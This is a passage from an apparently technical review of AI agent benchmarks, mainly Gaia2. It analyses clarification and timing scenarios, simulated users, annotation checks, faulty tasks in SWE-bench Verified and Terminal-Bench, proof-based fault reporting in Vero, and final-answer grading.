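| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 2025 | 62.1 | 27.3 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 79.4 | 58.0 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 69.2 | 51.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 63.0 | 25.6 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 39.2 | 18.1 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 48.4 | 26.4 | 31.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 2025 | 34.2 | 8.3 | 24.0 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 2026 | 51.7 | 25.5 | 35.7 |

The scaffolds changed between the two years, and the 2026 averages leave out runs in which the agent barely started. These differences limit the comparison, but GPT-5.4 scored only half as much as GPT-5 (high) on Ambiguity and nearly the same on Adaptability. The new scaffold is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Claude and Gemini improved in it. The default reasoning setting may contribute, because GPT-5 was also poor at Ambiguity when it reasoned little. However, GPT-5 (minimal) was also poor at Execution,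 unlike GPT-5.4. OpenAI may also have trained the newer model to interrupt users less, which would lower its Ambiguity score. Running GPT-5.4 at several reasoning settings in the original scaffold would help to separate these explanations.

Claude Opus 4.7 leads this group on both splits, but it passed all three attempts on only 43.2% of Ambiguity scenarios and 49.4% of Adaptability scenarios.

Feng and colleagues found evidence that Adaptability depends on changing plans when they tested systems that divide work among several agents. One of these systems, AutoAgents, sets up its team and plan before the work begins. It scored zero on Adaptability with each of three underlying models, although it passed 16% to 25% of Execution scenarios and 47% to 59% of Search scenarios. The fixed plan is the likely cause, but a system that can't resume after reporting to the user would also score zero.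 The researchers' own system, which can revise instructions midway, scored between 31.3% and 46.9% on Adaptability.

### What a simulated user adds

Other benchmarks let the conversation continue with a simulated user, a language model that is given a description of what the person making the request wants and knows, and plays that person. The benchmark can then test whether the agent's question obtains the missing fact and whether the agent acts on it.

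τ-bench and τ²-bench use simulated customers. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the customer also has tools and can, for instance, change a setting on their own phone. The agent has to work out the remedy and then explain it so that someone else can carry it out. Gaia2's Ambiguity split has nothing comparable, because the user disappears once the agent reports a problem.

ToolSandbox also has a simulated user, and some of its tasks withhold information the agent needs. According to Froger and colleagues, its verifier uses "milestones" and "minefields" to constrain what happens during a run. Minefields mark events that must not happen, so they suit impossible requests well. If an agent invents the missing detail and calls a tool with it, the verifier can fail it at that point, however sensible its final message sounds.

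Simulated users make mistakes. A simulated customer may make the task easier by revealing a fact before the agent asks for it. It may also make a competent agent fail by inventing a detail, accepting an offer that the real customer would refuse, or ending the conversation too soon. If such mistakes caused 5% of runs to fail, a perfect agent would pass 95% of single attempts but would pass three attempts in a row only about 86% of the time (0.95³ ≈ 0.86), assuming the mistakes were independent.

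Gaia2's scripted events avoid this problem because Kaida's reply is the same in every run, but a script can't answer a question its author did not foresee. The benchmark's designers chose to leave replies out of Ambiguity, although the platform can support them. Froger and colleagues rebuilt τ-bench and τ²-bench on ARE, and *ARE* describes a setting in which the agent waits for the user's answer before it continues.

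### Benchmarks of clarifying questions

Several benchmarks from 2026 concentrate on the decision that Gaia2's prompts largely make for the agent, which is whether to ask at all. *AM-Bench* (2026) gives agents full and underspecified versions of the same tasks and estimates the value of asking without simulating a reply. If a run contains a clarification request, it receives the average result of three runs in which the same model and scaffold had the full instructions:

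estimated result = (1 − C) × Y + C × F

Here C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 otherwise, Y is the actual result, and F is the average result with full instructions. An agent that succeeds in two out of three fully specified runs gets two thirds of a point whenever it asks. This scoring method removes the simulated user's errors, but it assumes that any question, however vague, recovers all the missing information. Li and colleagues' finding about vague questions suggests that this often gives the agent too much credit.

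*AM-Bench* also defines asking more narrowly than Gaia2. The agent has to openly request information, approval or permission, and expressing uncertainty is not enough. If the agent in the yoga example wrote, "I added five sessions, but the 18th clashes with your dinner," the message would meet Gaia2's guideline to inform the user but would not count as a clarification request in *AM-Bench*.

*When and What to Ask* (2026) introduces AskBench, which turns ordinary question-answering datasets into conversations with explicit checkpoints. It covers users who leave out necessary details and users who confidently state something false. Reusing existing datasets makes new test items easy to produce, but the items only test answers to questions, so a wrong guess has no side effects such as deleting a contact or booking a cab.

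Agents can also ask too many questions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a software agent can question a simulated user once before writing code. Excess questions wasted the user's effort without improving the result, because the irrelevant information they brought in offset anything useful. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes two benchmarks for longer tasks. LHAW contains 285 task variants with information missing, and models differ widely in how they seek clarification. HiL-Bench penalises agents both for asking needless questions and for failing to ask when they should, so an agent can't do well by always asking.

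*CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to clarify, shows why a benchmark should count both kinds of error. It reports how often an agent asks when an instruction is vague, and how often it makes the right decision across vague and complete instructions. Agents with similar asking rates differed substantially in how often they made the right decision. If 60% of the instructions in a test were vague, an agent that always asked would score perfectly on the first measure but make the right decision only 60% of the time.

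## Testing whether an agent acts on time

In most agent benchmarks an agent can't be late, because the environment doesn't change until the model produces an action or a tool call. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls such environments synchronous. They work well for coding, where the files stay the same while the agent reads them. But they can't test whether an agent acts on time when asked to message Jo if she hasn't replied within two minutes, because an agent that thinks for an hour gets the same result as one that thinks for a second.

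Zheng (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, warns that freezing a simulator while the model thinks can overestimate an agent's performance. Zheng instead converts the model's thinking time into simulator frames and advances the simulator by that many frames after each decision.

### How time passes in Vending-Bench and Gaia2

In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. *ARE* points out that the simulation's clock moves only when the agent acts. New events, such as customers' purchases, arrive together each simulated morning. The agent has to plan ahead, but it can't miss a sale by thinking for too long.

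In Gaia2, the clock keeps running while the model generates text. If the model takes 40 seconds to choose its next step and a friend's message arrives after 30, the model can't read the message until the following step begins, at least ten seconds later.

### What the Time scenarios ask for

Froger and colleagues distinguish four kinds of task, according to what triggers the action and whether the agent has to repeat it:

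| Trigger | Once | Repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| A set time | Send Jo a follow-up in two minutes if she has not replied | Delete new emails every minute for four minutes |
| An event | Buy red running shoes as soon as the shop has a size 6 for under $100 | For two minutes, delete any email containing "Black Friday" as soon as it arrives |

Annotators could combine these. In an example from Froger and colleagues' April 2026 talk, the agent emails friends about a party and picks a time that suits everyone. The friends reply after different delays, so the agent has to track who has answered and wait for the rest. Time scenarios also contain distractor events.

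Every scenario must be solvable within five minutes, which makes annotation and evaluation easier but also makes response speed unusually important. If a user wants a reminder tomorrow morning, a one-minute delay in the agent's response will rarely cause a problem, but in a five-minute scenario that minute is a fifth of the time available. The split also provides little evidence about whether an agent would remember to send the reminder the next day.

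### The tolerance window

In the cab scenario, the agent messages the colleagues the user is meeting and orders a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes. No agent can place the order at exactly 180 seconds, so the verifier accepts a range of times. One part of Froger and colleagues' appendix describes this range as "centered" on the correct time, but another part allows an action to be 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. Meta's *Judge System for Scenario Validation*, the documentation for the released verifier, gives different figures again:

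| Source | Early | Late | Accepted interval for "after 3 minutes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Froger and colleagues, appendix | 5 s | 25 s | 175–205 s |
| Meta, default settings | 10 s | 25 s | 170–205 s |
| Meta, worked examples | 5 s | 20 s | 175–200 s |

None of these intervals is centred on 180 seconds. Meta recommends the default settings for reproducible results, so people who run the released software will normally get the window of 170 to 205 seconds. It probably matters little which of the first two windows produced the published scores, because they differ only for orders placed between 170 and 175 seconds. Both have the same late limit, so an agent that is too slow for one is too slow for the other.

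The verifier counts the 180 seconds from the agent's own messages, so an agent that is slow to find its colleagues has no less time to order the cab. Delays after the messages do count. Suppose that after sending the last message, the agent calls the tool that waits for 180 seconds, checks Chats for replies and then orders the cab. The model has to generate a response for each of these three steps, and together the responses can take no more than 25 seconds, or about 8 seconds each. An agent could allow for its own slowness by waiting for less than three minutes, as long as it still checks for late replies.

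The verifier checks timing only when the recorded delay is longer than one second, so annotators record a two-second delay when the user wants something done "immediately". With the 25-second tolerance added, the agent passes the timing check if it acts within 27 seconds.

### Removing thinking time from the score

Froger and colleagues ran the Time scenarios in two clock modes. The default mode counts the model's real response time, while the "instant" mode counts each action as one simulated second, however long the model takes. Switching from default to instant mode raised GPT-5 (high)'s score from 0.0% to 34.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8.1% to 26.7%. Faster models, such as Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 (minimal), gained less.

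The scenarios, model and scaffold are the same in both modes, so the difference in scores is the number of points a model loses by responding slowly. GPT-5 (high) loses 34.4 points and Claude 4 Sonnet loses 18.6. Claude 4 Sonnet leads under the default clock, but GPT-5 (high) leads in instant mode.

Even in instant mode, GPT-5 (high) failed about two thirds of its attempts. In their talk, Froger and colleagues said that models can do the reasoning these tasks require but respond too slowly. That explanation fits only about a third of GPT-5 (high)'s attempts. In the others, the agent may have waited for the wrong length of time, reacted to a distractor or overlooked a colleague. Grading the same instant-mode runs without the timing check would show how many failed on timing alone.

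The published default score for GPT-5 (high), 0.0 ± 0.0, understates the uncertainty because the usual formula gives a standard error of zero whenever every attempt fails. Zero passes in 480 independent attempts are compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 0.6%, or about 1.9% if the sample size is taken as 160. The model is clearly very bad at these tasks under the default clock, but it might occasionally pass one.

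### More reasoning and later action

The trade-off between reasoning and speed is clearest in GPT-5, because only its reasoning setting changes. Each step up from minimal to high raises its Execution score and lowers its Time score.

Models that do well on Execution tend to miss deadlines, a pattern Froger and colleagues call inverse scaling. The pattern is much weaker across different developers' models. Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking has the highest Time score, 8.5%, and the second-highest Execution score, while Llama 3.3 70B is near the bottom on both. The Thinking version of Claude scores about the same on Time as the standard version. It writes more at each step but takes fewer steps, so extra reasoning does not always make an agent late.

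Slow reasoning can lower scores in other splits too. *ARE* reports that GPT-5 (high) lost about 10 points on Execution and 20 on Search when runs had a 30-minute limit. Meta's benchmarking guide gives the default limit as 1,860 seconds in one place and 900 in another, so anyone comparing slow models should check which limit applied.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the same trade-off over much shorter periods. Its benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks in six types of video game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The model reads a text description of the game and chooses an action, and the game continues under the previous action until the new one arrives. In one Snake run, the model chose a safe turn but took 824 milliseconds to respond, longer than the 667 milliseconds between moves. The snake had already moved by then, so the turn killed it.

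GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, took about 19 seconds to respond, while Jev, a model that chose from a list of actions, took about half a second. When the game paused during each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six game types. When the game kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Faster models did not always score higher. The best average, 16.62, came from a model that took 0.82 seconds, while one that took 0.25 seconds scored 7.42.

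Froger and colleagues argue that agents should adapt their reasoning to the time available, acting quickly on urgent tasks and thinking harder when there is no rush. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) tests a system of this kind, AgileThinker, which combines quick reactions with longer planning and did better than either method alone as tasks became harder and time shorter. Pan and colleagues instead had the slow reasoning done between attempts at the game, when GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures and wrote instructions for it. This raised Jev's average to 24.19. On Gaia2's phone, an agent could get some of the same benefit by working out the details of the cab order during the three-minute wait.

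### Parallel tool calls

Gaia2's standard scaffold allows one tool call per step, so an agent that has to send five messages at the same moment must generate five responses one after another. If each response takes eight seconds, at most four messages can fall within a 30-second window. *ARE* acknowledges that some Time scenarios require several actions at once, which makes them difficult or even impossible in this scaffold. It does not report how many, so the highest score an agent could reach in the scaffold is unknown.

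To test whether the scaffold was limiting the models' performance, Froger and colleagues let the models make several tool calls in one response. The table shows how this changed pass@1 (in percentage points) and the average length of a Time run.

| Model | Execution | Time | Length of Time run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | −6.3 | +0.8 | −3 s |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | +1.8 | +1.4 | −8 s |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | +3.0 | +1.5 | +23 s |
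| GPT-5 (low) | −1.0 | −1.3 | −207 s |

The changes range from −6.3 to +3.0 points overall, but only from −1.3 to +1.5 on Time, and all four Time changes are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 (low) finished its Time runs almost three and a half minutes sooner on average but did not score higher.

Parallel calls by themselves helped little in this experiment. Froger and colleagues conclude that the main limits lie in the models, since scores with parallel calls remain far below those in instant mode. But instant mode removes the delay of generating a response, which depends partly on the servers, so the models' abilities alone can't explain the gap. The experiment also left out GPT-5 (high), which had the most to gain from a faster scaffold.

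Even with parallel calls, the scaffold still delivers notifications only between steps, so the agent can't react to anything while it is thinking. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) presents AsyncLLM, a framework that lets existing models handle new input while they are still reasoning. Running the Time scenarios in a framework like this would be a stronger test of how much the scaffold matters.

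### What a Time score describes, and for how long

The default clock in *ARE* counts the time a model takes to respond but not the time lost to server failures, because *ARE* treats response speed as a property of the model and server failures as a problem of infrastructure. But speed also depends on the hardware and how busy it is, so a company could raise a model's Time score by moving it to faster chips, without changing the model.

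Meta's researchers also tried running scenarios in real time, without excluding the effects of server problems. Proprietary models scored lower, largely because their providers limited how often an agent could call them. The researchers left these results out because they were not reproducible. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can avoid these rate limits and report the hardware they used.

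A default Time score therefore measures the combination of a model, a scaffold and an online service on a particular date. It helps someone choosing an assistant at that time, but it can become outdated whenever the provider changes its servers. An instant-mode score does not depend on the hardware, so it remains valid as long as the model and scaffold stay the same, but it excludes the delays a user would experience. Publishing both scores with the measured response times would let readers distinguish a faster service from a better agent. Researchers could also run the scenarios at several fixed delays to find where each model starts to miss deadlines. Pan and colleagues did something similar by running their games at 1.5 and 2 times normal speed, which generally lowered scores.

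*Async-RBench* (2026) makes the timing of events independent of the hardware. In its 200 tasks, a main agent keeps working while other agents carry out parts of the job. A controller delivers their results when the task reaches a predefined state, instead of after a set number of seconds. All nine agents in the study completed fewer tasks when results arrived during their work than when they arrived in batches. Agents can evidently have trouble with interruptions even when they have no deadline.

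The newest Gaia2 Time scores, from Feng and colleagues in October 2026, are 25.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 28.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both are well above the 2025 best of 8.5%, though the samples were small. Both models belong to their developers' faster product lines, so some of the improvement may come from speed.

Future scores may also rise because developers train on the scenarios. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* trains on 458 of Gaia2's 800 public scenarios, from all five core splits, including Time. Its test scenarios use phones that the agents did not see in training. A developer who trained on all 800 could not make this check, and a higher Time score might mean only that the agent had learned when to expect each event.

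## Writing scenarios and checking that they are sound

Gaia2's scores are only as reliable as the solutions its annotators record. If an annotator records the wrong contact, every agent that picks the right one fails. Such mistakes can enter when a language model generates the phone's data, when a person writes the scenario, or when someone later adapts it.

### Filling the phone

*ARE* creates the people in its generated world first. It takes short character descriptions from the large PersonaHub collection and has Llama 3.3 70B expand each one to suit the place where the phone's owner lives. One result is Helena Mueller, a 43-year-old marketing manager in Berlin with a phone number and an email address. These people form the contact list, and one of them becomes the owner.

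The generator then fills the apps that depend on Contacts. For an email, it picks a contact, gives the model both people's profiles and asks it for a believable reason to write. It fills the calendar one week at a time, and after each week the model writes a summary that goes into the next week's prompt. The City app, which reports crime rates by postcode, takes its postcodes from the flat listings. When two apps conflict, the data in the more basic one takes priority. Some content is real. Each phone's shop sells 500 products from a public Amazon dataset, and every phone holds the same files, drawn largely from Wikipedia and other public sources.

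This order keeps names consistent, but not stories. Besides the mismatched times and missing photos, two people may be close friends in Chats and near strangers in their emails. If the two apps disagree about when a friend is visiting, a question about the visit has two defensible answers. Annotators explore the finished phone before they write, so they can avoid the contradictions they notice, but an agent that searches more widely may find others.

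### Writing the scenario

Annotators build each scenario in a graph editor, where every node is an event. In one of *ARE*'s examples, the user asks the agent to email their travel plans, the agent sends the email, and a message from a travel agent arrives that complicates the task. For each node, the annotator fills in the tool call, the events that must come first and any delay. *ARE* estimates that the editor makes annotation about five times faster than working by hand. Meta did not release the editor with the platform.

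The main rule is that only one set of write actions may solve a scenario, because the verifier has only one solution to compare with. For example, the phone has two messaging apps, Messages and Chats. If the user just says "tell Helena I'm running late", an agent could reasonably use either, but the verifier would fail it for using a different app from the annotator's. The prompt therefore has to make clear which app to use.

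Real users often leave such details out. According to the annotation guidelines, it is hard to write prompts that are precise but still realistic, and that don't give away the solution. Gaia2 mostly favours precision, so its scores measure how well agents work for unusually explicit users.

Messages that the agent writes must be short and neutral in tone, which makes them easier for the LLM judge to compare. Annotators also avoid sensitive topics and personal information about real people. They can attach a hint that explains the solution in plain language, so that reviewers can see what the annotator intended.

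### The four-person check

Four annotators then work on each scenario:

1. A writes the prompt and an event graph that solves it.
2. B receives the prompt without A's solution and builds a new graph. If the prompt is ambiguous, B can refine it.
3. C does the same without seeing either earlier solution.
4. D compares all three solutions. If they are inconsistent, D can reject the scenario or make small edits to the best version of the prompt.

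*ARE* illustrates the need for this with a request to delete every contact who has not messaged the user in the past month, when there are at least ten. If an annotator gets each deletion right 98% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance that a ten-deletion solution is fully right is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, so almost one solution in five contains an error.

If B and C are equally careful, all three solutions are fully right only about 55% of the time (0.82³ ≈ 0.55). D would therefore face a disagreement in nearly half of these scenarios, even when the prompt is perfectly clear. But D can compare the solutions one deletion at a time. The chance that at least two of the three annotators are right about a given deletion is

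0.98³ + 3 × 0.98² × 0.02 ≈ 0.9988

and the chance that the majority is right about all ten is 0.9988¹⁰ ≈ 0.99. D uses judgement instead of counting votes, but the calculation shows how much three independent attempts can add.

The attempts by B and C also test whether the prompt is ambiguous. For example, "the past month" could mean the last 30 days or the previous calendar month. If B and C read it differently, their solutions will probably differ and expose the ambiguity. But if everyone reads it the same way, D sees three matching solutions, and an agent that takes the other reading fails. A last-minute edit by D is also risky because the procedure doesn't include a fresh attempt at the final wording.

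Automated checks can miss the same kind of error. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks in which agents apply written policies, traced errors that affected both how a reference solution was generated and how it was replayed. Replaying the reference can't expose such an error, because the replay repeats it.

Froger and colleagues report that an average human annotator can solve every Gaia2 task. This is good evidence that the tasks are possible, but it is not a human pass rate under Gaia2's verifier. A person with the 98% accuracy assumed above would still fail the ten-deletion task on about 18% of first attempts.

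### Checks on the graph

The editor also checks the graph while the annotator is working and reports an error if it breaks one of these rules:

- The graph starts with the user's first message, and every other event connects to it.
- Every turn ends with a message from the agent to the user.
- Only a new user message or an environment event can follow that message.
- Messages between the user and the agent all lie on a single branch.

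The rules give every scenario a definite sequence of turns. If two parallel branches each contained a message from the user, for instance, the platform could not determine which turn came first. The editor also flags contradictory timings. A graph can pass all these checks and still contain a wrong solution, such as one that deletes the wrong contact.

### Using models to find bad scenarios

After the human review, Meta's researchers looked at how often models passed each scenario. A 100% success rate suggests that a scenario is too easy, and 0% suggests that it is impossible or that its prompt is badly specified. *ARE* reports that this check uncovered various broken scenarios that the reviewers had missed.

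A 0% success rate means little after a few runs. An agent with a 10% chance of passing will fail three runs in a row 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). After 64 runs, the chance of no successes falls to about 0.1%. Even then, the scenario may be very hard rather than broken, so a person still has to look at it. Success rates are also poor at revealing false passes, because a verifier that accepts wrong solutions makes a broken scenario look easy.

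The researchers also used agents to calibrate difficulty, since tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for models. This can bias a benchmark against the agents that the designers happen to use. Imagine 1,000 draft scenarios and two equally capable agents with different strengths:

| | Agent B passes | Agent B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A passes** | 350 | 150 |
| **Agent A fails** | 150 | 350 |

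Suppose agents A and B each pass 500 of 1,000 scenarios, and B passes 150 of the 500 that A fails. If the designers keep only the scenarios that A fails, A scores 0% and B scores 30%. A reader would conclude that B is much better, though the difference comes entirely from the selection.

Gaia2's bias is probably much smaller, because a rule against scenarios that models *always* pass removes far fewer scenarios. *ARE* refers only to "internal agents", so readers can't tell which models the calibration put at a disadvantage. Calibrating with agents from several developers would spread the bias more evenly, and publishing the success rates from before the selection would let others estimate its size.

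Discarding scenarios with no successes may also remove sound ones that are too hard for current agents but would distinguish better agents later.

### Templates

A parameterised template can generate scenarios without an annotator for each one. *ARE* gives the example "How many {object} did I receive from {contact} in the last {duration}?" The object can be emails, messages or events, and the contact can be anyone in the contact list. A script computes the correct answer for each combination. With three kinds of object, 100 contacts and ten durations, this template would yield 3,000 scenarios.

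Templates suit early experiments with a new ability, before a developer pays for human annotation, and tasks that run too long or have too many steps for a person to annotate. But the developer has to foresee every awkward case when writing the script, such as two contacts with the same name. A mistake in the script can affect all 3,000 scenarios, while an annotator's mistake usually affects one.

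*ARE*'s own sample code shows how easily a check can go missing. Its template asks the agent to create a meeting for 10 am tomorrow, invite someone, and email them with the subject "intro meeting". The script checks the meeting's start time, the invited person and the email's recipient, but not the subject line. An agent that wrote the wrong subject would pass. (The code is only an illustration of how to build a template, not part of Gaia2.)

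Templated scenarios also resemble one another more than human-written ones do. *ARE* warns that agents may excel on them but struggle with natural requests. An agent that has learned to count emails from one contact can probably count them from another, so 3,000 versions of this question provide much less information than 3,000 different tasks.

### Reusing a scenario in a changed environment

Noise and Agent2Agent can reuse the Gaia2-mini scenarios without new annotation because the verifier doesn't check how the agent found its information. The question about where most of the user's friends live has the same answer whether the agent opens Chats itself or asks another agent to look. A benchmark that required a particular sequence of tool calls would need a new solution for each version.

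A scenario can be reused with changes only if the correct solution stays the same, and random events can alter that solution by accident. In the friends question, a random one-to-one message in Chats from a contact who had never written before would create a new friend and could change the answer. In the scenario where the agent deletes emails containing "Black Friday", a random advertisement with those words would require an extra deletion. The noise therefore has to be irrelevant to the particular scenario. Translation can also change the correct solution, as it did when the request to delete one American contact no longer specified a single contact.

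Reusing scenarios also repeats their mistakes, so a wrong recorded solution to a Gaia2-mini scenario appears in a core split and again in Noise and Agent2Agent.

*ARE* suggests using the same approach to test memory, safety or security, at much lower cost than building new benchmarks.

### The difficulty of staying ahead of the models

Annotators struggled to write Search questions that frontier models would fail, and the rules on answers limit their options. Adding steps makes a question harder but also makes the recorded answer less reliable. At 98% accuracy per step, a single annotator gets a 20-step solution fully right only 67% of the time.

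*ARE* compares this to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers may be wrong. When a strong model disagrees with such a test's answer key, the key may well be wrong.

Meta's researchers responded by aiming for simple tasks in complex environments rather than the reverse. A request to find one appointment is easy to state and check, but harder to carry out as the phone fills with similar appointments. They also planned to improve the annotation tools and to give the verifier more computing power or better tools than the agent it judges.

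### How SWE-bench Verified screened its tasks

Each SWE-bench task pairs a bug report from a public software project with the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. The agent sees the report but not the tests, and nobody wrote the two to fit each other.

One bug report describes a function in the scikit-learn library that ignores its `copy` setting. The developers had decided to retire the setting, so the test requires a warning with the exact wording they chose in a discussion that the agent can't see. An agent fails the test if it makes the setting work instead.

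OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a search for such tasks, in which 93 software developers screened 1,699 candidates. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then rated every task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the report was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed any task that received even one rating of 2 or 3.

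Reviewers for OpenAI flagged 38.3% of the SWE-bench tasks they checked for underspecified reports and 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. In total, OpenAI discarded 68.3% and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set and 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and did not just make the benchmark easier.

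OpenAI called the filter "likely to be overzealous". If each developer wrongly flagged a sound task 10% of the time, three independent developers would remove 27% of the sound tasks (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27). But the rule also catches more real faults. If each developer missed a given fault half the time, all three would miss it only one time in eight. SWE-bench could lose some sound tasks because it had collected them in bulk. Gaia2's scenarios are written by hand, so it makes sense that D can repair a prompt instead of rejecting it.

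SWE-bench's screeners judged whether a valid solution might fail, while Gaia2's annotators B and C have to produce a solution. Producing one is slower, but it can expose a hidden requirement that someone who only reads the task would overlook.

### Faults that survived the screening

The screening missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark). In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a working fix with a different function name fails.

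This supports Gaia2's use of low success rates to find broken scenarios, but it doesn't show how much more common faults are among the tasks that models fail, because OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks in the same way.

Low success rates are less useful for finding unfair tasks when models have seen the answers in training, because an unfair task can then look like a sound one that only the best models solve. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model recalled it from the software's release history in its written reasoning.

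The 2024 screening focused on tests that reject correct solutions, and developers had only a free-text field for reporting tests that accept wrong ones. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a later audit that found 26 of the 500 tasks had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 also had faulty tasks, although its tasks went through human review, checks by language models and deliberate attempts to cheat before release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and some had more than one. The instructions and tests disagreed in 57% of the faulty tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed in 43%, such as a software package or a website, and the computing environment was inadequate in 29%. Gaia2's self-contained phones are unaffected by most outside changes, but a prompt can still disagree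 with its recorded solution.

Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to gather evidence and propose repairs, which the benchmark's maintainers then reviewed. Judged against the final list of repairs, the agents flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 needed repair (57.1% precision), and missed eight faulty tasks (71.4% recall). That is accurate enough to help decide which tasks people should check first, but not to change tasks automatically.

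The repairs raised some agents' scores by more than ten percentage points, while the two weakest agents scored slightly lower. When a repair made a task easier or harder, Buchanan and colleagues recorded the change and did not adjust the task to restore its old pass rate. This avoids the bias of calibrating to particular agents but makes old and new scores harder to compare.

### Letting agents prove that a task is faulty

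An agent that suspects a task is impossible usually cannot report this in a way that the benchmark counts. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lets agents do so. In this benchmark, agents write software and prove that it meets its specifications, which state precisely what the software must do. They write the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Vero has 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in total, and an agent solves a project only if it proves every specification.

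Agents can also submit a proof that the benchmark itself is wrong. Vero accepts three kinds, where *r* is the reference program that the designers supplied and *p* is any program with the required functions:

1. The reference program breaks at least one specification: ¬(S₁(*r*) ∧ … ∧ Sₙ(*r*)).
2. No program can satisfy a certain specification: ¬∃*p* S(*p*).
3. No program can satisfy a group of specifications together, although each is possible alone: ¬∃*p* (S₁(*p*) ∧ … ∧ Sₖ(*p*)).

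An example of the third kind came from a project that reads Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. One specification required the program to accept "=" as padding. Another required it to reject every character in a range that included "=". Human reviewers had missed the conflict, but an agent proved it, and the designers excluded "=" from the range.

During development, this process found 38 faulty specifications. They were only 1.4% of all specifications, but they affected nine of the 43 projects (21%). As with the ten deletions, a low error rate per item leads to a high error rate overall when every item has to be right. The designers repaired all 38 before testing agents for the published results.

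Two agents did most of the searching. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the faults and OpenAI's Codex found 30, with 25 in common, so together they found 38. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Codex found 25 of Claude's 33, or 76%. If it also found 76% of all the faults, there were about 40 in total (30 / 0.76), and both agents missed about two. They probably missed more than two, because two language models are likely to miss the same faults.

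People still had to decide what each proof meant and how to fix the problem. In one project, several specifications failed for very long inputs. The designers' first repair was also wrong, and the second agent caught the error. Ye and colleagues then proved that the reference program satisfied seven repaired specifications in that project, which is stronger evidence than finding no new counterexample.

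The proofs can show that specifications are impossible to meet, but not that they describe what the designers wanted. One project involves the assignment problem, for example matching workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its reference program uses an efficient method that is hard to reason about. Three of the four agent configurations replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment. This program meets all 19 specifications because none of them covers speed, but it would be far too slow for practical use.

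Gaia2 could not adopt this system directly, because no proof checker can determine what a user means by "the past month". It could still let an agent object to a scenario by citing evidence on the phone, such as a recent message from a contact whom the recorded solution deletes. A script could confirm that the message exists and when it arrived, so a human reviewer would only have to decide how to interpret the request.

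## Grading the final answer

Final-answer grading takes the least work of any way to score an agent, and it suits tasks where the user only wants information. The grader compares the agent's short answer with a reference answer recorded in advance and ignores how the agent reached it.

### How the comparison works

GAIA grades an answer in four steps:

1. The agent receives the question and a prompt that fixes the format. Its reply must end with the words "FINAL ANSWER" and then a number, a few words or a comma-separated list. Unless the question asks for them, numbers have no units or thousands separators, and strings have no articles or abbreviations.
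2. The tester extracts that last part of the reply.
3. A script normalises the answer, which means removing differences of format that don't matter. The rules depend on whether the reference answer is a number, a string or a list.
4. The script checks whether the result matches the reference answer exactly. There is no partial credit.

One question asks for a fast-food chain's total sales from food, excluding drinks, based on an attached spreadsheet. Mialon and colleagues show GPT-4 answering "$89706.00", which counts as correct even though the reference answer has no dollar sign.

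BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require long searches of the web. In one, the agent must name a school using only clues such as a three-day event it held in 2002. The answers are short, as in GAIA, but an LLM judge decides whether the agent's answer means the same as the reference. The judge can accept "NYU" for "New York University", while a simple script would reject it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) combines short-answer and multiple-choice questions, and testers commonly use an LLM judge for these too.

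### What the method does well

Most of the work goes into writing the questions. Mialon and colleagues estimate that each GAIA question takes two hours of annotator time, including checks by two more annotators who answer it independently. They kept 68% of the questions as first written and corrected or removed the rest. After that, grading takes almost no work, and a script always gives the same answers the same score.

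When only the final answer is graded, leaderboard organizers don't need to run the agents. GAIA keeps the answers to about 300 questions private. A team runs its own agent and uploads a file with one answer per question, optionally with the trace.

The method also doesn't penalise an agent for taking an unexpected route, such as writing code to query a clinical-trial registry instead of using a search engine.

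Gaia2's Search split still works this way, since its only write action is the message to the user.

### Errors in matching text

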